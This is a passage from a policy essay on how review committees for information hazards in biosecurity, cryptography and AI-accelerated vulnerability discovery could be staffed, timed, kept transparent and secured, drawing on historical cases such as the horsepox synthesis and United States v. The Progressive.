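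Appeals also have drawbacks. An outsider has to argue against a restriction without seeing the withheld material. An appeal to a committee of three also brings in at least two new members, who have to see the material to judge the appeal. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it falls from 86% with three people to 77% with five. Navaie describes appeals only against restrictions, so a colleague who thinks a planned release is too dangerous has no similar way to stop it.

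### What the reported audit tested

The preprint reports an audit of eight influential papers, which tested a scoring system and not the committee itself. The system gives each paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight principles, such as transparency and independent verification. The audit had a reliability score of κ = 0.79. κ measures how far two people's scores agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

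A second person scored only three of the eight papers, and the two scorers agreed on 83% of the 24 pairs of scores. This suggests that two people can apply the scoring system in much the same way, although 24 pairs is a small sample. Navaie chose the papers for variety rather than at random and describes the audit as an in-house check.

A paper could earn full marks for transparency without releasing everything if it listed what it withheld, explained why, gave a way to get access and set a condition for reconsidering the decision. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 scored zero, meaning it offered neither usable material nor a plan for access.

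Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt the code alone, because it would burden them but not their competitors. He suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require it. He also proposes a trial in which a journal, funder or laboratory applies the rules to one group of projects and compares that group with another. Until such studies are done, he says, people should treat the code as a well-specified proposal, not a proven one.

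## Who sits on the committee, and what the public is told

People who can tell whether a new result is dangerous have usually spent years in its field, so they may gain or lose from the decision to publish. The review bodies described so far differ in how they handle this problem and in how much they tell outsiders.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Power | Default | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
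| Breit's uranium subcommittee, 1940 | Six physicists and chemists | National Research Council | Advises editors, who agreed to cooperate | Wait for clearance | Little; Breit described its subject as isotopes |
| NSA cryptography review, 1981 | NSA staff, plus an appeal committee of five | For appeals, the NSA's director (two) and the President's science adviser (three) | Advises authors | Publish | Authors get reasons, as far as secrecy allows |
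| US biosecurity board (NSABB), 2004 | Up to 25 voting members from science, law and security | US health secretary | Advises the government | Publish, unless misuse would be direct and soon (2012 rule) | Names, minutes and reports |
| New US funding review body, 2026 | Officials and outside experts | Federal funding agencies | Controls access to funding for risky projects | No money until cleared | An annual report without sensitive details |
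| ASM journals | Editor-in-chief and a committee with biosecurity board members | The publisher | Editor decides | Publish | The procedure |
| IBBIS access committee, 2025 | Biosecurity experts | IBBIS | Decides who receives withheld material | Withhold until approved | That the material exists, and how to apply |
| Conjecture's policy, 2022 | A coordinator, project members and trusted outsiders | The company | Binds staff | Keep secret on request | The policy, but not the number of secrets |
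| Navaie's committee (proposed), 2026 | Lead investigator, safety reviewer and outside expert | The research organisation | Approves restrictions | Publish | Members' names and a log of restrictions |
| Forum proposal, 2018 | Trusted people | Not specified | Decides, if the author asks | Wait for an answer | Contact details and perhaps some names |

Several of these bodies can only advise, but the new American one will be stronger. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), potentially dangerous projects can receive federal money only if the body confirms that they fall outside the ban.

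### Specialists and outsiders

In 2016 the biosecurity board's members included a microbiologist, a biochemist, a bioengineer and the director of a national biodefence laboratory (NSABB, 2016). They could all understand a worrying paper, but they also worked in fields whose funding or reputation might suffer if the board advised against publishing it.

A few committed members can change the outcome. In the voting model used earlier, five impartial members voting by majority wrongly release a moderately harmful idea 3.1% of the time. This rises to 12.1% if one of the five always votes for release, and to 40.4% if two do.

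Outsiders can balance these interests and contribute other knowledge. Intelligence officers know more about attackers, and public health officials know whether a warning would be useful. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, one expert wanted ethicists and policy specialists involved because researchers talking among themselves would miss how large or imminent a risk was. Another thought it was a mistake to expect a few people with very similar backgrounds to solve the problem in private.

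But outsiders can misjudge how hard an attack would be. A third expert complained about exciting stories in which someone builds a devastating weapon in a garage in two months. The expert said it would take years and probably fail, since virologists need decades of training just to work with one family of viruses. A committee of non-specialists would have to rely on specialists to explain this, so a one-sided choice of speakers could still mislead it, which was Osterholm's complaint in 2012. A reasonable compromise is to let specialists with a stake answer questions while people without one hold most of the votes.

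### How far experts agree about misuse

The choice of members would matter less if experts usually agreed about which research is dangerous. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. There were four projects:

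- using insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria
- expanding the genetic code so that cells can make new kinds of protein
- helping a fungus evade the immune defences of cockroaches
- making bacteria produce psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug

Participants read a few pages about each project they assessed and answered questions adapted from US government guidance. They then rated the project's misuse risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

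The experts disagreed widely. On two projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Greene and colleagues had expected experts to agree more than students did, but found no evidence of this.

On average, two experts who assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight precautions, which is hardly better than chance. Experts recommended an average of 2.43 precautions, and two people recommending them at random at that rate would agree on about 58%. These averages give a rough κ (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.05.

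No expert wanted to stop the fungus or genetic code projects, but two of eight wanted to stop the insect project and one of eight the psilocybin project. If these proportions are typical, a random panel of five, the minimum size for an American institution's review group, has a 23.7% chance of including nobody who would stop the insect project and a 51.3% chance of including nobody who would stop the psilocybin project. A committee would need 18 members to have a 90% chance of including someone who would stop the psilocybin project, although one reviewer out of eight is weak evidence of how common that view is. A panel that starts out in agreement may also become more certain as its members talk.

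Agreement doesn't show that the experts were right, either. The fungus project got the lowest average risk rating, but iGEM regards it as a near miss and changed its rules on gain-of-function projects in 2019. The team had designed a genetic switch to limit the fungus's spread but had not addressed how someone might misuse its methods.

Real committees may agree more than these expert reviewers did, because the reviewers worked alone and could not question the project teams. Greene and colleagues also deliberately chose projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. However, a committee is most useful for these borderline cases.

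In the study, participants who were excited about a project or familiar with its subject did not rate it as significantly safer. However, they had no personal stake in these student projects, so this is weak evidence about people whose careers depend on a decision.

Greene and colleagues recommend that members form their views privately and all share them before any discussion, so that confident or senior people do not dominate. They also want reviewers to state exactly what harm they expect and how it would happen. Navaie's form collects similar information. But a form may expose disagreements more than it improves judgement. Students in the study rated each project before and after a long set of structured questions, and their average ratings barely changed.

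### Conflicts of interest and terms of office

Most conflict rules deal with money and direct involvement. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record conflict-of-interest disclosures at the start of a meeting, and members with a conflict must stay out of the decision. Applicants to the National Biodefense Science Board, a separate American advisory body, must disclose their finances before joining, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*. The board's 13 voting seats include four for industry, four for academia and one for an organisation representing health care consumers.

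These rules do not cover a flu researcher who owns no shares and has no connection to a disputed paper, but who may still fear that a refusal would lead to restrictions on the whole field. Sponsors are another concern. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and COI* (2025), people choosing members for the Academies' oversight committees should consider the effect of including a sponsor's employee. A review committee could do the same for anyone who depends on the author's funder.

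People without conflicts of interest can still share blind spots. All 18 experts in Greene and colleagues' study came from the United States, Canada or Europe. None of them thought synthetic biologists were too cautious, but 29% of the students did.

Terms have to be long enough for members to gain experience but short enough to keep them from becoming entrenched. NSABB members serve overlapping terms of up to four years but can stay until they are replaced, which helps explain how some served for about nine. ASPR limits members of the biodefence board to three terms of three years, only two of them consecutive. Regular turnover brings in new opinions, but it also increases the number of people who know secrets. A five-seat committee with three-year terms and no reappointment would have 20 members over 12 years. New members should therefore not see old cases unless the committee reopens them.

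The power to dismiss members matters as much as the length of their terms. In 2014 the government removed 11 of the biosecurity board's 23 members, who learned of it in an email on a Sunday night. Two told Begley and Morgan (2014) that they had received no warning. Even if the reason was ordinary turnover, members who can lose their seats so easily may hesitate to offend the officials who appointed them. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would give them more protection.

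Vacant seats are a less obvious problem. The biosecurity board's charter, posted on NIH's website, allows a meeting with a majority of the eligible voting members. With only five seats filled, three people could act for a board designed to have 25.

### An international committee

Dangerous information crosses borders, but most of these review committees answer to one government, company or publisher. In the bird-flu dispute, countries where H5N1 was already widespread had no vote on whether they would see the results.

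HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012) required every member of the biosecurity board to have a security clearance. Clearances let members hear classified evidence about attackers, which the 1981 cryptography group could not do. But governments seldom clear foreigners, so the same rule would exclude most of the world's experts. The 2024 charter no longer mentions clearances.

The World Health Organization has the strongest claim to appoint an international committee, since nearly every government belongs to it. But letting every government nominate reviewers would be dangerous. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites American reports that Russia and North Korea, both WHO members, have offensive biological weapons programmes. A nonprofit such as IBBIS can choose its reviewers more carefully, but governments have not agreed to accept its decisions.

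WHO's member states could agree on the rules, and a small panel chosen for expertise could apply them. The panel's members should serve as individuals, as HHS required of the biosecurity board's voting members in 2016, and not as representatives of their countries.

The rules would also have to settle how much risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it. Greene and colleagues suggest copying American nuclear regulators, who set a limit so low that almost everyone should accept it and then require whatever precautions are needed to meet it. An international body could debate such a limit in public without discussing any dangerous idea. The limit would be hard to apply, because a future attacker is harder to model than a reactor accident.

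### What a committee can publish

A committee has to make separate decisions about publishing its members' names, its criteria, the existence of each decision and the reasons for it.

Publishing names lets authors check whether a reviewer is a competitor and lets the public see who has been left out. It also exposes members to lobbying, harassment and recruitment by spies. The biosecurity board accepts this risk. Even when the board meets in private, the government must prepare a report that includes members' names and business addresses. It would be safer to publish the full list of members but not who handled which case, as journals do with referees. Navaie's proposal goes further by naming the people who sign each restriction, which makes them easier to target.

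Public criteria help authors recognise a problem before they ask anyone. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes an online tool, developed at the Dutch government's Biosecurity Office, that researchers can use to assess their own work. A 2025 bill in the US Congress would let a new board add categories of risky research by majority vote, but the board would have to publish them.

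Critics worry that such lists reveal to attackers what experts fear. The danger depends on how detailed the list is. Most people could guess that it includes making a virus resist vaccines, but a list of particular genetic sequences would be much more useful to an attacker. Keeping sequences secret can also weaken screening. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the US government withholds some of the DNA sequences it considers dangerous from the people who check DNA orders, so those people may not recognise a dangerous order. Managed access suits this case because the people who need the list are few and identifiable.

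Publishing criteria also achieves little if their meaning is unclear. *Biosecurity Policy in the US* criticises the phrase "significant threat with broad potential consequences" in an American definition as too vague for reviewers to apply consistently.

Bakerlee and Alexanian avoid some of these problems by listing topics that seem safe. For example, their guidance allows people to mention that some companies don't properly check DNA orders, but not to name them. A committee could do the same, using settled cases to show what it does and doesn't allow.

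Revealing that a decision exists lets people appeal it and lets later discoverers learn that someone has already considered the problem. But a notice that the committee has refused a paper on a named subject is an attention hazard. Publishing yearly totals would avoid this. If a committee reported that it had considered 60 submissions and withheld four, readers could judge how strict it was without learning what the four were about. The totals should combine many fields, because a single refusal in a narrow field might be easy to identify.

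If the committee reports a decision only as part of a total, outsiders cannot challenge it, and the author may be the only person able to appeal. This drawback is probably worth accepting when the idea itself is hazardous. When only certain details in an otherwise harmless paper are dangerous, the paper can include a notice that something is missing.

A committee's reasons for a decision are the most useful thing it can publish, because other scientists can correct mistakes in them and future committees can learn from them. They are often also the most dangerous, because a convincing explanation of why a result is dangerous may show readers how to misuse it. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that after several organisations called for reviews of misuse risk, little was published about how reviewers should or did carry them out.

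An independent reviewer can reduce this problem by reading the full reasons and publishing a verdict on them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists a recent example from AI, in which SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its findings. SecureBio called this the first review of its kind. A committee could submit a sample of its refusals to the same kind of check, as long as it could not stop the reviewer from publishing criticism.

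The committee should at least disclose what kind of reason it has for withholding information. One of 80,000 Hours' experts said that people often stay quiet about suspected foreign weapons programmes because an accusation would harm diplomatic relations, rather than because the information would help anyone build a weapon. Diplomacy may justify silence, but if the committee called such information an information hazard, its other warnings would become less credible.

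### The committee as a target

A committee that works well accumulates a collection of dangerous ideas, sorted by people who understand them. Thieves would find this collection more valuable than any single laboratory's files, and members might be tempted to use what they had read.

Screening committee members offers limited protection. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small groups of trusted people from inventing new biological threats together, because it is very hard to tell who is trustworthy. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. Both had passed official vetting. People can also reveal secrets through carelessness, as American soldiers did when they put nuclear weapons secrets into online flashcards.

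Small panels limit what one person can reveal. If all five members of a committee have read the 50 dangerous ideas it has judged, one disloyal member could reveal all 50. If each idea instead went to three people from a pool of 15, each member would know 10 on average. The larger pool is more likely to contain someone disloyal, but that person could do less harm.

Smaller panels also make worse decisions. By Greene and colleagues' figures, a panel of three has a 42% chance of including nobody who would stop the insect project, compared with 24% for a panel of five. Separate panels might treat similar cases differently, or miss two ideas that become dangerous in combination. A single coordinator who read short summaries of every case could look for such combinations, but seeing every case would make the coordinator the most useful person to bribe.

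*Partial descriptions* reduce what members need to learn. A committee could ask authors to leave out the details at first, as Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff did with their contact form, and to describe only the field, the type of danger and the people who might build a defence. Sometimes the committee could then send the author to the right agency without learning the idea. This would not work for most idea hazards, and an author who has misunderstood the danger may leave out the detail that matters.

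Deletion keeps the documents from leaking, but members could still disclose what they remember. It also destroys evidence that the committee might need for an appeal or for comparison with a later submission. Keeping only a hash, as in the Bad I.D.E.A. scheme, would not help the committee recognise the same idea in different words.

Government bodies may not be free to delete their records. Under its charter, the biosecurity board must handle its records according to federal rules, and the public can request those records unless an exemption applies. A private committee would have more freedom to delete records, but outsiders would be less likely to find out what it had done. After a decision, it could delete the technical details and keep a short offline record that two people would have to open together. The committee could then still recognise many repeated submissions while storing much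 less information that could be stolen.

### Newcomers and weak arguments

Many complaints about secrecy in biosecurity come from people inside the field. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe in *Bioinfohazards* how someone can end a discussion "by fiat" by calling its subject an information hazard, since explaining why may be hazardous too. They say this happens even when the information is already public. Talented people may then conclude that nobody is working on serious biological threats and choose another career.

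One of 80,000 Hours' experts had trouble defining the problem when starting out, because nobody would state it clearly. Another said a few people had used information hazards to gain great influence. This expert had checked those people's reasoning on other subjects and found too many mistakes to justify such trust. The expert suspected severe errors in their ideas about biological threats too, but could not identify any without seeing the arguments.

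Secrecy can also stop outsiders from noticing a danger. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student in the early 1970s who mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist, who saw a danger her laboratory had not thought through, warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused tumours in small animals and could make human cells look like tumour cells.

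Practitioners accept much of this criticism. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that such caution is "awful" for people's understanding of the subject, but they still advise newcomers to avoid new threats. In their experience, the details of a speculative threat rarely change what someone should work on, because better masks, cleaner air and disease monitoring would help against many different pathogens. They also think people underestimate how long an idea can stay hidden. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, although it seemed obvious once someone had explained it.

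Bakerlee and Alexanian give an invented example to show why even a few years matter. Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and everyone will learn about it in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would extend the period of danger from 20 years to 30, which increases the risk from that design by half. They say this would add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but it would actually increase the total by 2.5%, for example from 4% to 4.1%, which is still a lot of harm from one disclosure.

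Two of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed also defended caution. One was annoyed by colleagues who found a frightening paper and then wrote another explaining how to misuse it. The other worried that public discussion might inspire more attackers and preferred to speak only to the people who needed to know. The interviews cannot show which view is more common, because 80,000 Hours chose the participants and published only 11 answers.

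The two sides disagree more about general discussion than about technical recipes. Newcomers can learn a lot from historical cases and safe examples, but these won't help them check a claim that some secret threat deserves most of the field's money. A committee could check such claims and publish its verdict, including when it found the argument weak. That would help only if the committee's voting members included people outside the group that made the claim. Otherwise the committee would give official approval to judgements that newcomers already have to take on trust.

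## How fast the committee must answer, and what it can do about people who do not ask

An author who asks a voluntary committee for advice can stop waiting at any time and post a preprint, which takes about a day. Imperiale and Relman noted in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (2017) that more and more biologists were already skipping peer review this way. Each week of waiting also gives rivals more time to publish first, so a slow committee would lose the authors who face the most competition, even if they had meant to cooperate.

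### How long comparable reviews take

Research ethics boards, which check studies on human subjects, are the best-documented comparison. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* gives median times from the organisation that accredits American boards: 10 days for an exempt study, 18 for an expedited one and 42 for one that needs the full board. Mount Sinai's *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* gives much longer medians for that New York medical centre, 47 days for expedited review and 71 for full review.

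In the accreditor's figures, a full-board study gets its first review after a median of 14 days, so most of the 42 days come later, presumably while researchers answer questions and revise their plans. Infrequent meetings add to the delay. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval for international multicenter clinical studies* found a median approval time of 35 days, and 56% of the research centres surveyed had a board that met only every one or two months. If a board meets once a month, a proposal waits 15 days on average before the board discusses it. An information hazard committee should therefore convene a panel whenever a case arrives.

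Ethics boards can speed up their reviews. Pearce (2026), a strong critic of these boards, cites a scheme in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* that cut one review process from 63 days to 18.8. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the committee reduced its median time for expedited reviews from 15.5 working days to 9.5 during the COVID-19 pandemic. But 9.5 working days is still about two weeks, and the committee's regular reviews became slightly slower.

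In computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually sets a deadline for the company to fix it. Traditionally, the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to software companies, has published them after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team has allowed 90. Embargoes on flaws in the Linux operating system last at most 14 days, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. These deadlines allow time for a repair. A review committee also has to decide whether a danger exists.

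### How many reviewers a quick answer needs

A simple example shows what speed would cost. It assumes the following:

- Authors send the committee 60 submissions a month.
- Two reviewers each spend half an hour on every submission.
- They send 15% of submissions, or nine a month, to full review.
- Five members each spend six hours on a full review.
- Each member is a volunteer who gives ten hours a month.

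The first reading takes 60 hours a month and the full reviews take 270, so the committee needs at least 33 volunteers. Full review covers 15% of the submissions but uses 82% of the time.

In practice, 33 volunteers would be too few, because submissions arrive unevenly and a committee with no spare time never clears a backlog. Suppose the committee can complete *c* full reviews a month and *a* cases arrive. If it takes one case at a time, and arrivals and review times vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time to an answer as 1/(*c* − *a*) months. With nine cases a month, the results are:

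| Full reviews the committee can do each month | Volunteers needed | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 30 days |
| 12 | 42 | 10 days |
| 15 | 51 | 5 days |

Adding six volunteers to a committee of 36 cuts the wait from 30 days to 10. If submissions increased by 10%, the average wait would eventually reach ten months with 36 volunteers, but only about 14 days with 42.

Five half-time employees could do the same work as 42 volunteers, and they would be easier to convene. But each employee would learn about all 108 serious cases a year, while each volunteer would learn about 13 on average.

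The committee also has to decide how easily a submission goes to full review. In the voting model used earlier, a single reader fails to recognise a moderately harmful paper 15.9% of the time. If either of two readers can refer a paper, they miss 2.5% of the moderately harmful ones but also refer 29% of the moderately beneficial ones. With 60 submissions a month, this could nearly double the number of full reviews. Most real submissions should be easier to judge than those in the model, but a new committee would need to measure its own referral rate and recruit accordingly.

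### More reports and faster rediscovery with AI

AI can quickly increase a reviewer's workload, as software security has shown. *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), a post by Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau, gives figures for the private security mailing list of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week over the following year, and five to ten a day in early 2026. He blamed the earlier increase on worthless AI-generated reports, but most of the new ones were correct, and the maintainers had to bring in more people to deal with them. An increase from ten a week to five a day would more than triple the number of volunteers needed in the example above.

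AI also seems to shorten the time before someone else finds the same flaw. Tarreau's list began to receive duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before. Douglas Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

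One participant in that discussion concluded that developers should treat any flaw found by AI as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. The kernel developers have partly adopted this view. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable", and under new rules people were to report AI-found bugs publicly.

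The developer Greg Dahlman disagreed that keeping flaws secret for less time was the answer. According to iTnews, he argued that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that ending embargoes would not change this. He also thought an AI model was unlikely to learn about a secret flaw from one user and reveal it to another during an embargo, because training a new model takes much longer than 14 days.

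This evidence applies only partly to scientific research. Many people search the same Linux code with the same tools, and they can often test a suspected flaw on an ordinary computer. A result that needs months of laboratory work is harder to duplicate. Theoretical ideas and biological designs made in software are more like Linux bugs, so a committee should ask authors how they found their results. If a short question to a public AI model was enough, secrecy may gain only a few weeks. That could still be worthwhile if the likely attackers would never think to ask it, or if someone can build a defence in that time.

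### What silence should mean

A committee has to tell authors in advance what happens if it misses its deadline. If authors may then publish, the committee has a strong reason to answer, and nobody can suppress a paper by ignoring it. But a dangerous paper may get out because a reviewer was ill, and someone could send dozens of worthless submissions to make the committee miss its deadlines.

If authors are expected to wait until the committee replies, an overworked committee blocks every paper it has not read. Authors who have heard nothing have little reason to keep waiting, and a voluntary committee cannot make them. They might publish without its review and stop trusting it.

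If the committee has not answered, whether the author should publish or wait depends on how much the committee already knows. A submission that no one has read yet is probably harmless, since serious hazards are rare. The committee could therefore promise a first answer within three working days and let the author publish if none arrives. Once two reviewers have found a specific danger, the author should wait for an answer, but only for a fixed period, such as 30 days. The committee could extend this period once if it told the author why. An author who had already described a severe danger could agree to the longer wait from the start.

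Emergencies need a separate route, because a warning about a disease already spreading may be useless after 30 days. One member on call could arrange a same-day conversation with the author and the relevant health agency, and leave the decision about publication until later.

### Judging the project before it produces a result

Deadlines matter less if review starts before the author has anything to publish. At that stage the author has not yet invested months of work and has no result that a rival could claim first, and the committee can suggest a safer experiment. It can also stop a project altogether. Imperiale and Relman give the example of trying to make HIV spread through the air. Nothing suggests that the virus is evolving in that direction, so they see no benefit to weigh against the risk.

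Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, propose a detailed version for biosecurity projects at RAND, an American research organisation. It has four stages:

1. While writing a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form about possible information hazards and benefits. This usually takes less than 30 minutes, and a researcher who expects no hazard can skip most of the risk questions.
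2. If the organisation approves the project, the team answers 16 more questions within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint. This takes about an hour.
3. The team scores the hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for consequences. The organisation's leaders use these scores and the team's written answers to weigh the risks against the benefits, and they can call in a review board of internal and outside experts.
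4. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publishing, to catch hazards that nobody expected.

The two scores place the project in one of four risk groups. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would go ahead, but the team would publish its results without the methods or sensitive data. In the next group up, the team would share results only with people who need them, and in the highest group it would not do the research.

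Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the scores alone. A 0.01% chance of disaster and a 1% chance can receive the same likelihood score, although the second carries 100 times as much expected harm. They recommend estimating the expected harm directly when an event is unlikely but very severe.

The forms take one team little time, but if 1,000 projects completed both at the start, their researchers would spend up to about 1,500 hours on them. Suppose four of those projects are dangerous, and the first screening flags three of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have 53 projects to examine, 50 of them harmless. At 30 hours for each full review, the false alarms would take another 1,500 hours. Atanda and colleagues tried the questions on RAND projects but do not report how often the questions raised false alarms.

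Funders can reduce this burden by reviewing fewer proposals. Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), funders check only proposals that have already passed scientific review, and assess a proposal in detail only if a short screening finds a particular kind of pathogen work. Researchers whose proposals reach the later steps need a plan for reviewing sensitive results before publication and another for pausing work and notifying the funder if they find something dangerous. The guidance does not yet cover projects done entirely on computers.

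Early review cannot replace a check at the end, because some results surprise everyone and some projects never go through a funder's review. Atanda and colleagues' final assessment deals with surprises only if the team recognises them. If the lead researcher reports no hazard, the organisation's leaders normally just sign the form.

### Which institutions can reach people who do not ask

The horsepox project shows how a scientist can avoid several kinds of oversight without breaking any rules. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built the virus from mail-order DNA with money from Tonix, an American drug company (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). According to NTI's *Risky Business*, American dual-use rules did not apply because the work was privately funded and done in Canada. They probably would not have applied to a federally funded project in the United States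 either, because horsepox was not on their list of agents.

Canada's rules covered dual-use research regardless of who funded it, but they left the assessment to the scientist's own institution. Evans spoke to Canadian authorities about the project. ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox* quotes the biodefence expert Gregory Koblentz, who thought the rules should have caught the project. Two journals rejected the paper before a third published it in January 2018. The people who could have stopped Evans were spread across several institutions, and none of them could make the final decision.

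| Who can act | What they can refuse | Whom they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Money, before the work starts | People with private or foreign money |
| Employer | Laboratory space, staff and permission | Independent researchers |
| Journal | A respected place to publish | Authors who go to another journal or a website |
| Preprint server | A quick and visible place to publish | Authors who use another server or their own site |
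| Government | Permission, under threat of punishment | People in other countries |

*Antipodal Biosecurity?*, a comparison of American and Australian oversight, argues that publication is probably the least practical stage to regulate and recommends focusing on funding. That makes sense for expensive experiments, but funding rules would miss a theorist who needs no grant.

A funder can reach researchers it does not fund by setting rules for the institutions that employ them. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* cites American rules on recombinant DNA. If an institution takes federal money for such research, the rules cover all its work of this kind, including studies paid for by private companies. A group of large funders could similarly require every institution they support to send hazardous results to a committee. This would reach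 many privately funded scientists, because most universities depend on outside grants.

Preprint servers could close the easiest way around journal review. They would need to hold only the few papers that raised a concern, and a shared committee could judge them. An author could still post the paper on a personal website, but fewer people would see it there, and journalists would be less likely to notice it.

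### Consulting whoever refused first

An author who can keep asking committees may eventually find one that approves. In the voting model, asking three independent five-member committees instead of one raises the chance of wrongly releasing a moderately harmful idea from 3.1% to 9%.

The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports, has a rule for this problem. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require a member, before granting a licence, to consult any other member that has refused an "essentially identical" request, unless that refusal has expired or been withdrawn.

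The second government must hear the earlier objection but can still say yes, so the rule does not give every member a veto. Funders, ethics boards, journals and review committees could adopt the same rule. If one journal refused a paper as too dangerous, the next would have to ask why before accepting it.

An identical idea is harder to recognise than an identical export. The Australia Group checks whether a request involves the same chemical or biological agent, or similar equipment, for the same customer, but an author can rewrite a paper and change its title. A shared register of refused papers would help, but it would also be valuable to anyone who stole it. A simpler method is to ask authors at submission whether anyone has refused the paper on security grounds and, if so, whom to contact. Some would lie, but journals and employers already punish this kind of dishonesty. Editors would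 also have to record security concerns separately from scientific reasons for rejection, so that the next journal could ask about them.

### What American courts allow

The US government can seldom stop someone from publishing. American courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a *prior restraint*, violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not justified the restraint.

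The closest precedent involving a dangerous technical idea is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even if a private citizen produces it.

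In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not consider it a set of instructions for building one. Much as a review committee would, he weighed the serious damage to freedom of the press if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. He also relied on the existence of a law passed by Congress that covered this information, which the Pentagon Papers case had lacked.

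The magazine appealed, but no higher court ruled on the order. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

The order delayed publication by about half a year, and the lawsuit made the article famous. The order bound the magazine but not others who might work out the design. It is also a weak precedent for other fields, because no appeal court has approved Warren's reasoning and a government that wanted to stop a paper on biology or AI would usually have no law like the Atomic Energy Act. Export law might restrict some technical details, but using it to forbid publication would raise the same constitutional objection.

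These limits apply to the government. A private journal may reject any paper, and authors may promise a private committee that they will wait, so a voluntary system can restrict publication in ways that a court would probably not let officials impose.

### Giving authors a reason to ask

An author who expects a paper to be harmless gains little by submitting it for review. The committee could at least remove the risk of losing credit by issuing a dated receipt, much as journals preserved physicists' priority in 1940. If it recommended secrecy, it could also confirm to an employer or a promotion panel that the author's unpublished work was good.

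Protection from blame may be a stronger incentive. An author who had followed the committee's advice could point to it if someone later misused the work, and a funder could promise not to punish researchers who reported a hazard promptly. Atanda and colleagues describe a proposal by Snyder and others for an independent authority that would give researchers routine technical help and let them report incidents without punishment. It would keep stronger penalties available. However, protecting authors may shift the blame to reviewers. Reviewers would then have reason to refuse too often, because the public would hear about a disaster that followed a mistaken approval but might never hear about a vaccine delayed by a mistaken refusal.

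Paying people to stay silent could encourage them to look for hazards, as the Bad I.D.E.A. scheme showed. A small fixed fee for the time an author spends on the review would avoid most of this problem, because it would not depend on how dangerous the idea was.

Criticism from colleagues doesn't reliably deter people who have decided to go ahead. Evans told Michigan Public (2018) that "someone had to bite the bullet" and that occasional abuse did not particularly bother him. He knew his work was controversial, and a committee could have offered him little he wanted, except perhaps an easier route to publication.

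Other authors never suspect that a result is dangerous, so rewards for asking won't lead them to ask. In 1940, for example, McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium without connecting it to fission. Journals and preprint servers could ask every author two or three specific questions about misuse, and send the paper to the committee if an answer raised a concern. Authors would not need to have thought of the danger beforehand, and most would finish in a minute.
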